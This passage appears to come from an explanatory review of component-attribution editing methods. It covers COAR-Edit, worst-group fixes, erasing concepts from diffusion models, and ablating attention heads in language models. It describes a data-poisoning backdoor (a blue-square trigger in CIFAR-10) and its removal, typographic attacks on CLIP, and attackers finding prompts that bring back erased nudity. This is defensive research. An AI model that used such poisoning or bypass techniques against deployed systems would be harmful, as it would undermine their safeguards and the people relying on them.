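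The edit also has a smaller effect on unfamiliar kinds of image. Shah and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, and on ImageNet*, which shows the usual classes in altered conditions, like at dusk or in water. Accuracy on fences fell from 54.9% to 27.5% on the drawings and from 70.3% to 42.9% on ImageNet*. Overall accuracy stayed at 24.5% on the drawings and 60.8% on ImageNet*. For fences, the model kept half of its original accuracy on the drawings and about three fifths on ImageNet*, compared with three tenths on ordinary photographs. The eight filters seem to matter most for fences that look like those in the target images.

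Edits of 15 filters also reduced accuracy on "folding chair", "military uniform" and "revolver" by varying amounts. Accuracy on "revolver" stayed above 50%.

### Helping the worst group

A classifier can learn a shortcut that works for most of its training data but fails for a minority. Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, tests for this. Most waterbirds in the training data appear on water, and models tend to misclassify the ones on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair. Few of the blond people are men, and models often misclassify those men.

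Shah and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each dataset in the ordinary way. They then took target examples from the worst-performing group and reference examples from the others. On Waterbirds, the edit raised accuracy on that group by 19 points without lowering overall accuracy, which had been 87%.

On CelebA, the edit that produced the 38-point gain also lowered accuracy over all test images from 96% to about 91%. Accuracy averaged over the groups, with each group counting equally, rose from 84% to 90%. The two averages moved in opposite directions because blond men make up so little of the test set. Whether the edit improves the model depends on which average matters to the user.

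Shah and colleagues emphasise that the method does not need group labels for the whole training set. It does need them for the target and reference images, and for the validation set, because the researchers chose $k$ by tracking worst-group accuracy there. Someone who didn't know which group was failing could not follow this procedure. They also describe the gains as comparable to those of specialised training methods, but give no side-by-side figures.

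Later editing methods have used the same benchmarks. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) changes one weight, with an adjustable strength, and reports the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds among the methods it compares. Past a certain strength, worst-group accuracy falls again because a different group becomes the worst one. COAR-Edit could overshoot in the same way if $k$ were too large, which is another reason it needs group labels for validation.

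Other researchers edit *features* instead of filters. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that expresses a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), ablating such features in CLIP ViT-B/32 raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 77.78% to 85.56%, and overall accuracy from 92.78% to 94.17%, with the best of many combinations of layer and autoencoder. Another combination lowered worst-group accuracy to 76.11%. The best result nearly matches COAR-Edit's worst-group accuracy without the loss elsewhere, but this model started with a much smaller gap to close.

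On Waterbirds, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) edits a linear classifier that runs on CLIP's output. It uses cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but follow features through several layers. The edit improved accuracy on waterbirds on land by 23%, compared with 5% for sparse autoencoders of the same size. This is in the same range as COAR-Edit's 19 points, but the models and starting points differ, so the figures don't show which method is better.

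*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) comes closer to the comparison missing from COAR-Edit's evaluation. It compares an edited ResNet-34 with versions of the same network that were fine-tuned or given group-robust training, and reports that reliance on the background fell greatly with only 10 cleansed samples.

### Disabling a known backdoor

In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that a pattern, called the trigger, makes the model give a chosen answer. Shah and colleagues added a small blue square to half of the airplane images in the CIFAR-10 training set. The resulting ResNet-18 scored 89% on normal test images but only 37% when the square was added to them, because it classified many of them as airplanes.

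The targets were images with the square, and the references were the same images without it. Ablating 25 filters, about 1% of the total, restored most of the lost accuracy and raised the correlation between the model's outputs on images with and without the square from 0.41 to 0.92. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a filter's output, suggest that the ablated filters respond to the square.

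Building these pairs requires knowing the trigger in advance. A real defender usually doesn't know it, and finding it may be the hardest part of the job. The result is therefore better evidence that a known trigger's effect is concentrated in a few filters than that COAR-Edit can protect a model from an unknown attack.

The two-sample t-statistic treats targets and references as unrelated, even though they come in pairs. A paired test, based on the difference within each pair, would remove the variation between images and might give a more reliable ranking from so few examples.

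### Making CLIP ignore written words

CLIP can classify images without training on the specific labels, by comparing each image with a short text for every label. But it also responds to words in the image, so it may classify a household object with "taxi" written on it as a taxi, which researchers call a typographic attack. Shah and colleagues tested CLIP on 180 images of household objects, using the words "taxi", "twitter", "EU" and "iPad". Accuracy was 95% without the added words. The main text reports 51% with words added digitally and 54% with real words in the scene, but the appendix swaps these two figures.

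The researchers used images with digital text as targets and the same images without it as references. They chose $k$ using only digital text. Ablating 300 rows, 0.4% of the total, raised accuracy on new images by 38 points for digital text and 32 points for real text. The gain on real text is the stronger result because photographs of real text were not used to select the rows. Still, the tests cover only four words and one small set of objects, and they don't measure how the edit affects tasks that require CLIP to read, such as recognising a road sign.

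Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, addressed the same weakness by ablating whole attention heads. They ranked the heads by the share of their attention that falls on text in an image, then added them to the edit one at a time. They remeasured accuracy after each addition, skipped any head that did not help, and stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had dropped by 1%. Remeasuring captures the heads' joint effect, including interactions, whereas COAR-Edit ranks its components once, on the assumption that their effects add up.

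Accuracy on attacked images rose by up to 22.06 points on a 100-class version of ImageNet, and by up to 31 points across all the attack datasets. One of these datasets, Disentangling, appears to be the source of COAR's 180 images. Most changes in accuracy on ordinary datasets were within 1 point, and the largest loss was 1.74 points. Hufe and colleagues recommend their models for uses where the danger of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text.

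The newest comparable work, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), identifies text-reading heads without class labels, partly by checking whether the images that activate a head's features share anything besides their text. It then shifts these heads' attention away from the image patches instead of zeroing the heads. Across five CLIP models and four benchmarks, this improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by no more than 1%.

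Liu and colleagues also offer a version that leaves most inputs alone. For each selected head $i$, it measures the size $\varphi_i(x)$ of the head's contribution on image $x$, and suppresses the head only if

$$\frac{\varphi_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} > \theta$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the head's mean and standard deviation on images without text, and $\theta$ is a threshold. This keeps the defence while reducing the cost on ordinary images almost to zero. COAR-Edit has no such condition, and its 300 rows stay at zero for every image, whether or not it contains text.

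## Whether locating a behaviour helps to change it in generative models

COAR-Edit relies on the common assumption that if you know which parts of a model produce a behaviour, you know where to intervene to change it. A year before COAR, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on facts in a language model. It found that the layer where a fact seemed to be stored was almost unrelated to the best layer to edit when rewriting that fact.

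### Finding a fact and rewriting it

To find the fact, they used causal tracing. Given a prompt such as "Paris is located in", this method adds random noise to the model's representation of "Paris", so that the model no longer predicts "France". It then reruns the noisy prompt many times, restoring the original values in a different part of the network each time. The effect of a layer $\ell$ is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

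$$\text{effect}(\ell) = \frac{p_{\text{restored at } \ell} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and six billion parameters. They then tried to replace the true answer for each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that makes a small, calculated change to one weight matrix in a chosen layer. They repeated each edit at nine different layers and measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise.

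Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, since edits were generally no more successful where the tracing effect was large. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

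The last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. ROME's average success was above 96% at every other layer, so tracing had little variation to explain among them. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variance, 58.5% on average over all the combinations, and tracing still added at most 3.2%. Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up gradually across layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the model has stored at another.

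### Why both findings can be right

Shah and colleagues respond to this work in an appendix. They say it is contested whether localisation helps with editing, and they count their own edits as evidence that it does. They hypothesise that success depends on how well the localisation method captures causal effects and on how difficult the edit is, but they test neither.

The quality of the localisation method is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues repeated their analysis with a method much closer to COAR's. They set the outputs of groups of layers to zero and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. These scores did not predict ROME's success either.

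A more important difference is that COAR-Edit makes the same kind of change that COAR measures, so COAR's scores predict the edit's effect. Causal tracing measures the effect of restoring a layer's activations, but ROME writes new content into the weights. A layer that carries little of the original fact can still be a good place to insert a replacement.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that the benefit of locating a behaviour can depend on the type of edit. They tried to make a language model, Alpaca-7B, answer more truthfully by changing the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. When they added a fixed direction to each head's output, heads that seemed to encode truthfulness worked much better than random ones. When they instead trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random heads often did just as well. They also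 edited single heads, and 5 of 24 chosen at random matched the effect of fine-tuning the whole model.

Localisation can matter a great deal to COAR-Edit and very little to ROME. ROME optimises what it writes at a location, so it can make up for a poor choice of location, whereas COAR-Edit only selects which components to ablate. A successful edit with COAR-Edit therefore shows that certain filters are useful to ablate, but not that the behaviour resides in them.

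Comparing two localisation methods would not establish where a behaviour resides, because they could agree and both be wrong. *LACUNA* (2026) introduces a test that avoids this problem by fixing where a language model will store certain knowledge before training the model on it.

### Erasing concepts from image generators

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps, guided by a text prompt. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current image. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, applied COAR's linear formula to Stable Diffusion 1.4, treating each weight as a component. They call their method Component Attribution for Diffusion Models (CAD).

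They judged COAR's regression too expensive, because it needs 100,000 or more runs and a diffusion model takes many steps to generate an image. A run would not have to produce a finished image, since Shah and colleagues had suggested tracking the error in the predicted noise at a single step. But with individual weights as components, the regression would have hundreds of millions of coefficients to estimate. CAD instead scores each weight $w_i$ as

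$$\alpha_i \approx w_i \, \frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

where $J$ measures how strongly the model expresses a concept. This is gradient-times-parameter, which needs no ablations but predicted their effects much less accurately than COAR on classifiers.

The estimate may work better here, because it is most accurate for small changes and zeroing one weight disturbs a network far less than zeroing a whole filter. Nguyen and colleagues ablated small random sets of weights 1,000 times and report a good correlation between the predicted and actual changes in $J$. They did not compare the estimate with a regression. Their edits also remove the weights with the most extreme scores, and a test on random weights is weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate for those.

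For erasing a concept, $J$ is the average squared difference between two predictions of the noise:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| \Phi(x_t, \text{empty prompt}) - \Phi(x_t, \text{concept}) \big\|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is a partly noisy image and $\Phi$ is the network's prediction. If the prompt "parachute" leads to the same prediction as an empty prompt, the word no longer steers the image towards a parachute. CAD-Erase therefore zeroes the highest-scoring weights, about 0.1% of the weights when erasing an object.

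Nguyen and colleagues tested this on ten objects. After each edit, they generated 500 images per object and counted how many of them an image classifier recognised. The table shows their results, averaged over the ten edits.

| Method | How it edits the model | Erased object recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| CAD-Erase | zeroes single weights | 1.8% | 71.2% |
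| ConceptPrune | removes selected neurons | 13.3% | 66.0% |
| ESD | fine-tunes the network | 0.7% | 51.2% |
| UCE | recalculates cross-attention weights | 3.3% | 78.9% |
| RECE | continues from UCE's edit | 0.1% | 77.8% |

CAD-Erase removed objects more thoroughly than ConceptPrune, the other method that only deletes parts of the model, and did less, though still considerable, damage elsewhere. Erasing "chain saw" lowered its recognition rate from 69.0% to 0.0%, but also lowered the rate for the other nine objects from 79.2% to 69.2%. RECE also reached 0.0% and kept the others at 75.7%. RECE equalled or beat CAD-Erase on both measures for all ten objects, although Nguyen and colleagues describe CAD-Erase as on par with RECE and UCE.

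The comparison again shows that the best location depends on the edit. UCE and RECE change the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. CAD-Erase worked best in the feed-forward layers, and the table reports those results. When Nguyen and colleagues applied CAD-Erase to the cross-attention layers instead, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 25.4% of images, and recognition of the other objects fell to 42.3%.

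CAD was more competitive at removing nudity. On 4,702 prompts that tend to produce unsafe images, it cut nudity detections from 798 to 43, compared with 62 for ConceptPrune, the next best method, and 98 for RECE. Standard measures showed no loss of image quality on ordinary prompts. However, attackers with access to the edited model's internals found prompts that brought nudity back in 68% or 69% of attempts, depending on the attack, compared with 63% and 68% for RECE.

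The ranking changed on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, and neither method is clearly better across both models. On the newer model, CAD-Erase left 277 nudity detections and RECE left only 18. CAD-Erase also erased objects less thoroughly than RECE but preserved other objects much better, averaging 78.9% against RECE's 67.9%. It failed to erase "church", which remained recognisable in 38% of images.

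Nguyen and colleagues attribute the damage to weights that serve several concepts. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) supports this explanation with experiments that vary the model but keep the data and unlearning algorithms fixed. With all three algorithms, forgetting the target did less harm to other knowledge in models that kept concepts more separate. Better scores might therefore reduce the damage from CAD-Erase, but they could not remove the damage caused by these shared weights.

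CAD also identifies weights that appear to suppress a concept. Here $J$ is the negative of the ordinary training loss on five images of the object, and CAD-Amplify zeroes the weights with the most negative scores. Recognition of cassette players, which the original model rarely drew well, rose from 7.2% to 27.6%, and recognition of chain saws rose from 69.0% to 98.2%. Amplifying any of the five objects tested lowered recognition of other objects by about 4 points at most.

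In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues doubled the weights with negative scores instead of deleting those with positive ones. This erased objects almost as well, leaving 3.5% recognisable compared with 1.6% after deletion, and did about the same damage to other objects. They take this to confirm that the weights with negative scores matter. It also illustrates Wang and Veitch's point, because changing either of two separate sets of weights can produce nearly the same behaviour.

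### Attention heads that a task depends on

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) returned to random ablation and regression. They studied six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and 512 to 1,920 attention heads. In each run they zeroed the outputs of a random set of heads and measured the model's accuracy on a task, usually with 100 questions.

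They assume that only a few heads matter much for any one task and that the effects of removing them roughly add up. If $y$ lists the accuracies from $M$ runs, and the matrix $\Phi$ has a 1 wherever a run ablates a head, they fit

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M}\,\big\| y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x) \big\|^2 + \lambda \|x\|_1$$

This is LASSO, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A 1 here means that a head is ablated, so the most important heads have the most negative coefficients, the reverse of COAR's convention.

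A small number of runs is enough because few heads are assumed to matter. For mathematics on Llama-3.1-8B, each run switched off 2% of the 1,024 heads, or about 20. If accuracy barely changes, all 20 are probably unimportant. If accuracy collapses, at least one of them is probably important, and comparing the run with others helps to identify which. In theory, finding $k$ important heads among $N$ takes a number of runs proportional to $k \log(N/k)$. For five important heads, doubling $N$ from 1,024 to 2,048 raises this expression only from about 27 to 30, whereas testing heads one at a time would take twice as many runs.

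Bair and colleagues used 100 runs to find five heads whose removal lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 48.4 points. Testing all 1,024 heads individually and removing the top five lowered it by 47.9 points. A greedy search, which tests every remaining head again after each choice, needed 5,120 runs and lowered it by 55.4 points.

The saving is smaller if the user has to find suitable settings first. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 runs at each of three ablation fractions. Testing all nine combinations separately would take 1,800 runs, more than testing every head once.

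Ablating five heads reduced GSM8K accuracy by 23 to 61 points, depending on the model. Programming accuracy fell by 35 to 49 points in the Qwen models but only 7 to 12 in the Llama models. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by at most 3.7 points in these tests and in similar ones on swearing and rhyming. Ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6 points on average, so the choice of heads matters a great deal.

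The effect also held on other data and with another form of ablation. Ablating the heads found with GSM8K lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points. Replacing their outputs with average values lowered GSM8K accuracy by 36 points, compared with 41 for zeroing, so the damage is not mainly due to zero being an unfamiliar value.

The effect on other tasks was small partly because Bair and colleagues filtered out "universal" heads, which many tasks need and which their regression sometimes returned. Ablating a single universal head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in programming and 38 on the general benchmarks. The model often repeated itself or gave the same answer to every programming question. An edit based only on accuracy in the target task could easily include such a head, and COAR-Edit's reference examples are meant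 to prevent this.

A model's benchmark score can also drop sharply without the model losing the knowledge being tested. In the two smallest Llama models, ablating one head reduced accuracy to near chance on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. But accuracy fell just as far on MMLU, a general-knowledge test in the same format, so the head seems to help the model answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. In Llama-3.1-8B, no method that Bair and colleagues tried produced a large drop on WMDP, which fits Shah and colleagues' suggestion that some edits are inherently harder.

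Bair and colleagues describe the heads they found as necessary but not sufficient. When they kept only a task's own heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly. Earlier research partly explains what two of the mathematics heads do. One tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second, so the rest of the calculation has to happen elsewhere.

Bair and colleagues do not cite COAR, though they discuss Hase and colleagues' work and compare their method with ProxySPEX. Their design is very similar to COAR's, with two main differences. They score a few hundred or thousand heads for a whole task, while COAR usually scores many thousands of filters or weight vectors for a single example. They also need to find only the most important heads, whereas COAR is meant to predict the effect of any random ablation and so needs reasonable estimates for all the components.

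COAR's weights for individual examples can also be averaged to describe a task. In ordinary least squares, this average equals the weights from a single fit to the average margin, provided that every example uses the same ablations. A user who only wants to know which components matter for a task could therefore fit once and, if few components matter, might need far fewer runs.
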